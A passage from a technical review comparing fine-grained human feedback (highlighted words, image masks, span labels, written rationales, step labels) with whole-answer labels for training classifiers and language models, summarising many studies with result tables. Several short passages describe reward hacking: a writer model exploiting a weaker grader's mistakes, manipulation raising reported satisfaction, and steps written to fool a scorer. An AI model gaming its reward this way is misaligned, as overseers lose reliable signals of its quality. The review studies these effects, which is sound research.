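The ordinary penalty raised the average on the other four sets by about 0.9 points and left performance on the original source unchanged. Much of that gain came from having fewer bad runs. The models that actually relied on highlighted words did worse on every set of reviews. One likely reason is that highlights leave out context. In "I expected a tedious film and was wrong," an annotator might mark only the last few words, but a model needs the rest to interpret them. The 2007 result for classifiers trained on highlights alone fits this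 explanation.

This counts against the usual argument for highlights, that a model that relies on the right words will cope better with unfamiliar text. The argument could still hold for other kinds of text, because film reviews may contain few misleading cues for the highlights to correct. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only sentiment, with one pretrained model.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) also found mixed effects across a wider range of tasks. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, they applied a penalty on top-layer attention to four pretrained models and 14 task versions, drawn from six datasets. The average score improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, about what chance would produce. The improvement was reliable in only about ten, by the researchers' test of consistency across three runs, and five of those involved BERT, the oldest of the four models. The study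 mostly used default training settings, so careful tuning might give better results.

Its most favorable case was recognizing whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Highlights raised BERT's F1 score by 1% on test sentences about the training topics and by 14% on sentences about new topics, which closed much of the gap between familiar and new topics. But the other three models, including ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, gained nothing on new topics. The study did not test random highlights, so the 14% gain could include the same noise effect that Herrewijnen and colleagues found.

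It is also hard to predict which highlights will help. Kamp and colleagues measured how well a model could predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Contrary to their expectation, highlights that allowed better predictions did not tend to be better for training. In the hate-speech data, where several people had marked each post, models generally learned more from all the words anyone had marked than from only the words everyone had marked. An annotator who highlights sparingly may therefore leave out useful words.

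### Misleading cues in the training data

Highlights should matter most when labels alone would lead a model to learn the wrong rule. Herrewijnen and colleagues created this situation by changing the punctuation in some of a set of 500 film reviews. They replaced every period and question mark in the positive reviews with an exclamation point, and every period and exclamation point in the negative reviews with a question mark. A model could then classify the altered reviews from punctuation alone.

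They tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the pattern reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks. The table gives F1 scores for models trained with the cue in 75% of the reviews, averaged again over the five penalty formulas.

| Model and test reviews | No penalty | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unaltered | 55 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT, reversed punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
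| DeBERTa, unaltered | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| DeBERTa, reversed punctuation | 5 | 20 | 14 |

For BERT on unaltered reviews, human highlights improved the score by 22 points and random words by only 5. The random words never included the misleading punctuation, so both penalties discouraged attention to it. The difference must come from the words that the human highlights trained BERT to use instead. When the cue was in only 25% of the training reviews, the three versions of BERT scored 89, 89 and 88, so the content of the highlights made almost no difference.

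Even so, the highlights did not remove the cue's influence. BERT got almost every review with reversed punctuation wrong, so it still followed the punctuation whenever there was any. The highlights gave it a usable second rule for reviews without the cue. DeBERTa had learned such a rule without highlights, so better pretraining again provided much of the same benefit. Adding highlights gave DeBERTa only a modest advantage when the punctuation was reversed.

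Misleading text that first appears after training poses a different problem. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted distracting sentences into test passages. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married," for instance, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage that supported the claim. Their model had a selector that picks out relevant sentences and a predictor that sees only those sentences. The selector learned from task labels alone in some versions and also from marked sentences in others. For SQuAD, the marked sentence was the one that contained the answer. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for SQuAD.

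| Task | No marks: original | No marks: with distractor | Marks: original | Marks: with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 87.8 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Questions on a passage (MultiRC) | 65.4 | 63.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| Finding an answer (SQuAD) | 77.1 | 56.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 |

The marks raised performance on the original passages by 2 to 9 points, but none of that gain remained when distractors were added. Models trained with marks did lose more when distractors appeared, as Chen and colleagues emphasize, but they also started higher and ended up at about the same level as the others.

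The marked sentences had taught the selector what relevant evidence looks like, and good distractors look similar. On MultiRC, the selector picked the distractor in 59% of cases after training with marks and in 36% without them. The training passages contained no distractors, so the selector had never learned to reject them. When the researchers added random Wikipedia sentences to the training passages and trained the model not to select them, the loss on the claim-checking task fell from 8.8 points to 3.9. These added sentences were more useful for handling distractors than further marks on relevant evidence, and they required no annotators.

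### Masks and boxes on X-rays

Images often contain cues that an expert would never mark as relevant, such as differences between hospitals' X-rays in regions far from the lungs. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson et al., 2019) tested whether marking the relevant region helps a classifier ignore such cues.

The first experiment used artificial images in which the classifier had to tell one cross from two. In the 500 training images, a small box appeared in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. The test images swapped the corners. An ordinary classifier relied on the box's position and got the test images wrong. Every method that used masks of the crosses avoided this failure, although two gradient-based methods trained unstably and never reached the best performance.

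The X-ray experiments were more realistic. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospitals. In the version with a misleading cue, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, while 90% of those in the test data came from the other. The mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with bounding boxes around the affected areas, and the cue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. For each task, the researchers also made a version in which the cue and the disease were unrelated.

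They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the marks:

- **Scrambled background:** train only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.
- **Matched responses:** penalize any difference between the network's internal response to the full image and its response to the scrambled one.
- **Adversary:** train a second network to tell those two responses apart, and train the classifier to prevent it.
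- **GradMask:** penalize gradients outside the mask, calculated from the difference between the two classes' scores.
- **Right for the Right Reasons:** penalize gradients outside the mask, calculated from the two classes' log probabilities.

Each score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the classifier is following the cue in the wrong direction.

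| Method | Heart, misleading cue | Heart, no cue | Pneumonia, misleading cue | Pneumonia, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matched responses | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversary | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

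When the training data contained a misleading cue, the best use of boxes raised the pneumonia score from 0.20 to 0.68. Without the cue, no method beat ordinary training on pneumonia, and three did much worse. So the boxes changed how the model behaved on unfamiliar patients but did not reduce the data needed for familiar ones. On both tasks, ordinary training without the cue did better than any method that used marks to resist it. A hospital that can collect a balanced set of X-rays may gain more from that than from drawing boxes.

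These gains depended on tuning each method on validation images that had the same reversed cue as the test images. A developer who doesn't know that the training data are misleading wouldn't have such images, and could easily choose a setting under which the model follows the cue. The comparison also didn't include random boxes, so it can't separate the effect of an expert's judgment from the effect of discouraging the model from using large parts of the image.

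The experiment is best known for its results on saliency maps, which show the pixels that influence a decision. On pneumonia with the misleading cue, matched responses gave the best score, but their maps overlapped less with the expert's boxes than those from ordinary training. GradMask gave the greatest overlap, but its classifier did no better than guessing. Greater overlap therefore did not mean a better score here, although developers often treat a map that highlights the diseased area as a sign that the model will work elsewhere. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the box and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A cue can also lie inside the box, where none of these penalties applies.

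Penalties of this kind have worked better on other images. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments by Chefer and others (2022) and Rao and others (2023) as evidence that such penalties can make image classifiers more robust on unfamiliar data.

### Recent designs for misleading backgrounds

*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) tries to correct some of the weaknesses of earlier penalties. A rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so a model that must spread its evidence over the whole box learns to use the wrong pixels. The new penalty therefore applies only to evidence outside the box, and the model may use any part of the inside, because a rough rectangle can reliably show only the limits of where the evidence can be. The penalty is used only for images in which the disease is present and has a box drawn around it.

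*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a stronger penalty on models that have already learned to classify. One term rewards the model for relying on regions that show relevant concepts, and another discourages it from relying on the background. Used alone, these terms could destroy the model's ability to classify, much as the strict limits did for film reviews. The method therefore adds a third term that keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. But this term also preserves the original model's mistakes on the training images, including any that a misleading background caused.

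Another option is to change the images instead of penalizing the model. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a detector to separate the object from its surroundings, fills the hole it leaves, and pastes the object onto a randomly chosen background. If most of the training photographs of one bird species show water, the new images show that bird over land as well. The background then no longer predicts the label, so relying on it doesn't help the model in ordinary training, and there is no penalty that it could satisfy while still using the background. The detector also means that nobody has to draw masks, although each image needs a label for its type of background. The X-ray results give some reason to expect this to work, since ordinary training did best when the cue and the disease were unrelated. Swapping backgrounds would remove useful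 information when the surroundings are real evidence, as when a blurred object on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat.

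## Experiments with span labels and written reasons against whole-answer preferences

A language model writes whole answers instead of choosing from a few labels. A direct test therefore trains one model on whole-answer preferences and another on finer labels, then compares what they write. Most of these experiments use only one amount of training data, so they don't measure by what factor finer labels reduce the data needed.

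### A separate reward for each kind of error

Wu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 written answers so that it could answer factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators then gave both span labels and preferences for about 2,800 further questions. The researchers trained three reward models on the span labels. One scored each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, one scored each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and one scored the whole answer for missing information. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximize a weighted sum of the three scores and, in a comparison run, the score of a single reward model trained on the preferences.

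On 200 test questions, annotators rated the answers from fine-grained training better than those from preference training 61 times (30.5%) and worse 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The advantage was clearer for completeness, where the fine-grained model won 39 comparisons and lost 19. Preference training reduced factual errors but produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the starting model.

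The preference baseline was also weak. Its reward model matched annotators' preferences on only 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its own pairs correctly, probably because annotators can judge one kind of fault more consistently than overall quality.

Separate rewards also let a developer adjust the balance between goals. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers about a quarter shorter, but the share of sentences that the factuality model classified as factual fell from 82% to 76%. Removing the relevance reward made the model copy long stretches of the passages, and its answers grew by about three-quarters. Span labels that leave out one kind of error can therefore lead a model to make more errors of that kind.

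### Rewriting one disliked span at a time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used span labels to improve the answers themselves. Their questions asked for analysis or proposals based on a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, wrote two answers to each question. Four annotators marked the spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones.

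Llama then received its answer, the marks, the reasons and the document, with instructions to fix one disliked span at a time from left to right. An answer with three disliked spans gives a chain of four versions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each neighboring pair becomes a training example in which the later version is labeled as preferred. The two versions differ mainly in the disliked span, so the comparison is much more specific than one between two independent answers.

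The researchers compared these stepwise edits with three other kinds of pair: two independent answers ranked by an annotator, the original answer and its first edit, and the original answer and its final rewrite. They measured the results with Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons between models' answers. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

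| Training | Training pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preferences | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise edits led ordinary preferences by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. The human judges made only 263 comparisons among all seven models, so the 95% confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81% of comparisons. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons and also put stepwise edits far ahead, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

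The 22-point lead of stepwise edits over full rewrites was not statistically significant. When the researchers reduced the stepwise pairs to 277, the rating fell by only 14 points, so having many more pairs explains little of the stepwise edits' advantage over preferences. This shows that a developer can train on fewer edits, but the 277 pairs still came from the whole set of annotated answers. No run used fewer annotated answers, so the experiment doesn't show by what factor a developer could reduce annotation.

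Annotators spent 455 seconds on each pair of answers with the full procedure, including span labels, only 9% more than the 419 seconds they needed for a preference alone. Reading a difficult question and two long answers probably took most of the time either way. Because each pair of answers produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per training pair. They also warn against simply counting pairs, and the result for the reduced sample supports that warning.

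Annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so two people could mark different spans and each accept the other's choices. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark every error of three defined types, and those annotators agreed more on each type than on overall preferences. A developer who wants consistent span labels may therefore need to define the faults in advance.

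Much of the gain may come from the rewriting. Llama could already improve its answers once someone pointed out a fault, and a model that couldn't make good repairs would gain little from the same marks. The experiment also had no control in which the model rewrote randomly chosen spans or revised its answers without feedback. Such a control might have produced some of the same improvement without annotators.

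The training procedures also differed. Every model in the rewrite conditions was trained to imitate the final rewrites before learning from pairs, but the model trained on ordinary preferences was not. The model trained only by imitation scored 1377, about the same as the untrained model's 1383. Imitation could still have prepared the models to learn more from the pairs, so a fairer baseline would have included it.

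### Edits, single words and sentences

Other studies asked a stronger language model to make the edits. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave Claude-2 the losing answer from each preference pair and asked it to improve the answer with as few changes as possible. They replaced the original winner with the edited answer, so the number of pairs stayed the same.

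The reward model gives each token its own reward and scores an answer by averaging them. If the original and edited answers have the same length, and the unchanged words keep the same rewards, those rewards cancel out when the two scores are compared. In the tides example, changing "has no effect" to "has a smaller effect" would direct the training signal at those few words and not at the other eleven sentences.

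A model trained on ordinary preferences beat a fixed reference model in 46.5% of comparisons. Training on edited pairs with a single reward for the whole answer raised this to 51.2%, and using token rewards instead raised it to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the edited pairs account for nearly all the measurable gain. But token rewards cut reinforcement learning time from four hours to two. Claude wrote the edits and a Claude model judged the results, which may have favored models trained on the edits. Xu and colleagues also took the baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it.

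*TLCR* (2024) found the opposite pattern. In its method, GPT-4 receives both answers and edits the less preferred one. A program labels the tokens GPT-4 removed as negative and those it added as positive, and a classifier learns to predict these labels. During reinforcement learning, each token's reward is 2p − 1, where p is the classifier's probability that the token is positive. The reward is 0 when p = 0.5 and 0.8 when p = 0.9.

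On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, this method scored 5.04, compared with 4.68 for training on the original preferences. A control model that learned from the same GPT-4 edits, but with one reward per answer, scored 4.21. In this experiment, the edited pairs helped only when the reward showed which words had changed. The two studies used different preference data and tests, and their disagreement remains unexplained. Both found a better score at one amount of data, so neither measured how much data finer supervision saves.

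Sentence labels have also improved models that describe images. In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) had 15 annotators check 15,440 generated descriptions sentence by sentence for errors, such as objects that weren't in the image. The researchers also made a coarser version of the same data by labeling a whole description bad if it contained any error and good otherwise. They trained a reward model on each version and used it to help select the best of five new descriptions of each training image.

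The original model scored 960 on MME, a benchmark of short questions about images. Training with the coarse labels raised the score to 1,027, and training with the sentence labels instead raised it to 1,309. Both kinds of label came from the same annotations, so the comparison holds the annotators' effort constant. But the coarse rule gives a description with one error the same label as one with ten, so a count of errors would have been a stronger whole-answer baseline. Yan and colleagues also report 1,309 for their complete system, which includes an object detector, so the detector may account for part of the gap.

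*RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images, with 8 billion parameters, that gives written reasons for its verdicts. It predicted preferences between images better than all the open, score-only reward models in the comparison. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons or show how much they reduce the number of preferences needed.

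### Reasons that no person wrote

The threefold saving that Just and colleagues report comes from an experiment that did vary the amount of data. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 to 12,000 preference pairs, with and without written rationales. Their loss for each pair is

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(rationale | question, both answers, which one won).

The second term falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the given rationale when told which answer won and asked why. The constant γ sets the weight of this extra task. After training, the model answers questions without writing a rationale first.

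GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO leveled off at a win rate of about 60%. Training with rationales reached that rate with a third as many pairs and passed 66% with more data.

Comparing the two kinds of model directly gave a larger advantage. A model trained on only 1,000 pairs with rationales beat one trained on 11,000 ordinary pairs, which would suggest a saving factor above 11. But the model with rationales needed about 3,000 pairs to do as well against the starting model as the ordinary one did. The judge's preference for a certain style may explain some of the difference. On Orca, the model trained with rationales wrote answers averaging 364 characters, compared with 2,021 for the ordinary DPO model and 784 for the preferred answers in the training data. Some of the apparent saving may therefore come from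 learning to write shorter answers.

General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and conciseness, improved the model with fewer examples than detailed rationales, which discussed the particular answers. Just and colleagues suggest that general rationales recur across many pairs and are easier to learn. If so, training with rationales benefits more from repeating a few broad standards than from locating individual errors.

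A language model was given the winning answer in each pair and wrote a plausible reason for the choice. In most runs, it was the same model that the researchers then trained. The reasons therefore contain no information about the annotator beyond the original verdict. They can still reduce the number of labels needed, because training draws on what the model has already learned about why people prefer some answers. The result doesn't measure the value of reasons written by humans. If an annotator rejected an answer for an unusual reason, such as a term that their profession avoids, the model might attribute the choice to length or tone, and training might then reinforce the wrong lesson.

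Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on rationales shuffled among the answer pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct rationales. A model trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%. Correct content matters for this method, but besides removing information, these controls train the model to write irrelevant or false text, which could damage its answers. A better control would use harmless text of the same length, such as a summary of the two answers.

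Their theoretical argument gives limited support for the saving. It bounds the error of a model trained on n examples by an expression of the form √(K/n), so the number of examples needed is proportional to K, and rationales help if they reduce K. But one condition of the theorem is that the rationale is almost predictable from the verdict, and so adds hardly any information to it. A rationale such as "A wrongly denies the Sun's influence" doesn't meet this condition, because its words depend on the particular answers. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about the specific reasons that seem most useful.

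A developer can also add information to a preference without giving a reason. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains a reward model on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. When strength was estimated from agreement among annotators, the method matched ordinary training on a reward-model benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs, a saving factor of about 1.4. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, so the method may not reduce the number of human judgments. When annotators stated the strength of their own preferences, the gain was 0.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

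### Written feedback from a stronger model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested detailed feedback on tasks with no simple check of correctness. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model served as the expert, writing a critique and a numerical score for each answer it received.

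The baseline asked the expert to score every answer during training. The new method used a weaker model as the grader, in repeated rounds:

1. Train the writer to raise the weaker grader's scores.
2. Collect the expert's written feedback on the writer's latest answers.
3. Update the grader with that feedback and continue training.

The updates are necessary because the writer learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Without them, the grader's scores kept rising after a few hundred steps while the expert's scores fell. Ye and Benton updated the grader either by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's critiques. The table shows how much of the baseline's total improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgments it used.

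| Model | How the grader learned | Share of the baseline's improvement | Reduction in expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New instructions | Up to 35% | 50 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 3 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | New instructions | Up to 35% | 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

Only the two rows at 100% compare equal performance, so only the factors of 3 and 10 measure savings in data. The factor of 50 is the ratio between the roughly 150,000 judgments the baseline used for the full improvement and the 3,000 or so that produced 35% of it. The baseline would presumably have needed far fewer to reach 35%. For Haiku 4.5, new instructions were no better than the grader's original instructions, which achieved 39% without any update from the expert.

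Even the factors of 3 and 10 combine the effect of written feedback with the effect of having a grader at all. Any reasonable grader reduces the number of expert judgments needed, because it can score thousands of answers that the expert never sees. Comparing against a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores helps separate the two effects. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the writer exploited the scores-only grader sooner, and that grader's judgments quickly drifted away from the expert's, so the critiques did help. Ye and Benton used a model as the expert, however, and human critiques may be less consistent or less thorough.

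### Marked objects in games and chosen features of mushrooms

Control tasks allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can define good behavior and run each experiment many times. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) trained programs to play a simple taxi game and four Atari games. A trainer judged individual actions as good or bad. In the detailed version, the trainer also drew boxes around the objects that mattered, such as the ball and paddles in Pong. Even without the boxes, this feedback was finer than an outcome label on a whole game, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding the boxes.

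The method blurs everything outside the boxes in several ways and trains the program to assign each action the same value in the original and blurred images, so each judgment yields several training examples. In the taxi game and Pong, the program reached nearly the best possible play with 35% fewer samples and judgments. In the driving game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 with 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for an earlier method that learned from judgments alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding boxes to the same judgments brought no improvement.

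Blurring or cropping images without regard to the boxes didn't help, and in some games it made learning worse. This suggests that where the boxes were placed mattered, unlike the placement of highlights in many of the film-review experiments. But no run used randomly placed boxes, which would have been a closer comparison. A method that trained the program's attention to match the boxes failed in all five games, so changing the images was again more reliable than penalizing attention.

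A trained program supplied the judgments in these tests, but Guan and colleagues also ran a trial on Enduro with human trainers. In 30 minutes, the trainers gave 2,405 plain judgments or 2,026 judgments with boxes, only 16% fewer. Software found and tracked the cars and lanes, so trainers mostly had to deselect irrelevant ones. The program trained with boxes learned better despite having fewer judgments. The trial covered one game and three runs of each method, and its result depends on software that can recognize the relevant objects.

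Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, studied choices between imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as color, shape and smell. They asked people which mushroom was better overall, which was better on each feature, and which features mattered. If a person mentions only color, the method treats the other five features as irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap any of them between the two mushrooms and keep the same verdict. One comparison then becomes 2⁵, or 32, if all five differ, but it stays a single comparison if all six features matter.

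In simulations, the full method reached an accurate reward model with fewer comparisons than ordinary preferences did, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The same pattern appeared with real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. Peng and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of comparisons but don't state the size of the saving. Their reward models add up scores for known features. Swapping features is much harder in text, where nobody can swap the toxicity of two answers and leave everything else unchanged.

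A study with 36 people supported the simulations. Twelve gave ordinary preferences, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described which features mattered. Comparing features took significantly longer than giving preferences alone, but the group that also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer. Since that group had more to do, the result probably reflects differences between the small groups and is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes no extra time. The participants applied scoring rules that the researchers gave them, which is easier than explaining their own preferences.

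### Reasons as protection against misleading cues

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons change what a reward model learns from ambiguous preferences. Suppose a robot arm always has to choose between a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. Size and color predict the preferences equally well, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which matters. The reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does.

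The method represents the robot's behavior as a vector φ, the task description as θ, the reason as ψ and the reward as the product φ·θ. It splits φ into a part along ψ and a part perpendicular to it, and so splits the reward in two. Training makes the first part of the reward predict the preference with the Bradley-Terry formula. The stricter version also penalizes any difference between the two behaviors in the second part of the reward. If color lies mostly in the second part, the model can no longer use it to explain the choice. A looser version only requires the two behaviors to differ more in the first part than in the second, which suits preferences that depend on more than the stated reason.

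In a simulated task where the test data reversed the link between color and size, the method's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. One baseline ignored the reasons. Another, adapted from Peng and colleagues, learned to score behavior on the stated reason but did not suppress other features. These conditions favored the method because the researchers had built the misleading cue into the data and the reasons named exactly the feature that mattered.

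Hwang and colleagues also tested related robot tasks that had not appeared in training. A reason such as "avoids collisions" has the same vector in every task, so what the model learns about it in one task can carry over to another. Robots trained with the resulting rewards performed up to twice as well on the new tasks as those trained with the baselines' rewards. None of the methods received preferences for the new tasks, so the result shows better out-of-distribution generalization but does not provide a saving factor.

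## Experiments with step labels in reasoning and tool use

In mathematics and many tool-use tasks, a program can check the final answer, so outcome labels cost almost nothing. Step labels are expensive because someone has to read the solution. Developers therefore want to know how much step labels add when outcome labels are nearly unlimited.

### Two uses for a step scorer

A developer trains an outcome reward model on solutions written by a language model, teaching it to predict whether each final answer matches the known one. A process reward model instead learns to predict the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies these probabilities to get one score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90, and lowering one of them to 20% reduces the score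 to 0.18.

Developers use such scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, which leaves the first model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and training changes the model so that its answers score higher. If the scorer overrates a kind of bad answer that the model seldom produces, it does little harm in selection, but reinforcement learning can make such answers common. Good results in selection therefore don't show that training on a step scorer's scores will work.

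### School mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For outcome supervision, they showed a 70-billion-parameter model five worked examples, then repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate the worked solutions to about 7,100 problems. They also trained outcome and process reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem and, in some runs, to choose solutions or steps for further training.

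The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, the percentage in which annotators found a faulty step.

| Training | Method of choosing the answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
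| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Worked solutions, then outcome reward model's choices | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then process reward model's choices | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Imitating worked solutions hardly changed the share of wrong answers but reduced faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8%, for example, would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a fault and 31.7% if one were enough. Imitation also gives the model text to copy, so this difference doesn't isolate the value of judging steps. Replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model is a closer test. This lowered wrong answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%, and faulty reasoning from 4.4% to 3.5%.

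The difference was small partly because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with its own training labels, which were based on final answers, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. This fits the theory that outcomes can carry nearly as much information as step rewards. But the researchers warn that mathematics is a favorable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

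The experiment doesn't measure by what factor step labels reduce the data needed, because the process reward model didn't learn from step labels alone. Annotators marked the first major mistake in only 1,560 solutions, but the model started from the outcome reward model, which had already learned from 96 automatically graded solutions per problem. Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs fewer labels, since a final answer is 1 to 4 tokens long and a worked solution has hundreds. Lightman and colleagues describe the same study as showing that process supervision needs less data. Both descriptions can be right if the first counts tokens of human-written text and the second counts solutions.

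### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more step labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the advantage of process over outcome supervision at about 8%. This comparison was not controlled, because the outcome reward model was trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large.

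The researchers used the large process reward model to label solutions in place of annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on identical sets of 1 to 200 solutions per problem and varied only the labels. These were either labels for the steps up to the first error, the large model's rating of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. When the small reward models were used to choose among 500 solutions, step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's ratings of whole solutions worked better than answer checks, which also count solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

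Because step labels stopped at the first error, they added nothing to the verdict on a correct solution. On an incorrect one, they added only the error's location, which is worth 3.3 bits if the error is equally likely to be at any of ten steps. If 90% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong, a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average, and the location adds at most 3 more. Lightman and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, saying that when nearly every solution contains an error, it is of little use to learn that one more is wrong.

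They observe that a small amount of step supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision lead to similar performance, but they don't say by what factor step supervision reduces the data needed. Such a gap is compatible with the near-equivalence theorem, which allows the data requirements to differ by polynomial factors. Any saving in annotators' time would depend on whether an answer key exists. If it does, outcome labels need no annotator. Otherwise, an annotator has to look for the first mistake to judge the whole solution, so marking where it is takes little extra time.

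From the slopes of two learning curves, the researchers estimate that choosing which solutions to label made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. To choose them, they trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more. Of the solutions they selected, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those left. Like the more than tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues achieved with plain preferences, this gain comes from the choice of examples and not from the detail in each label. A fair comparison would use selected examples for both kinds of supervision.

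Results on unfamiliar questions are mixed. On 234 questions from recent American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the large process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training sets, so step labels may not explain the whole gap. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on easier MATH problems and found error rates of 60% to 70%, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

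In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect step rewards to have an advantage over outcome rewards. A model can earn an outcome reward by using a shortcut, such as associating certain wording with certain answers. A step reward rules out the shortcut if it can't also produce valid intermediate steps. The argument fails if a model can guess the answer and then write steps that fool the scorer.

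### Choosing among attempts to use tools

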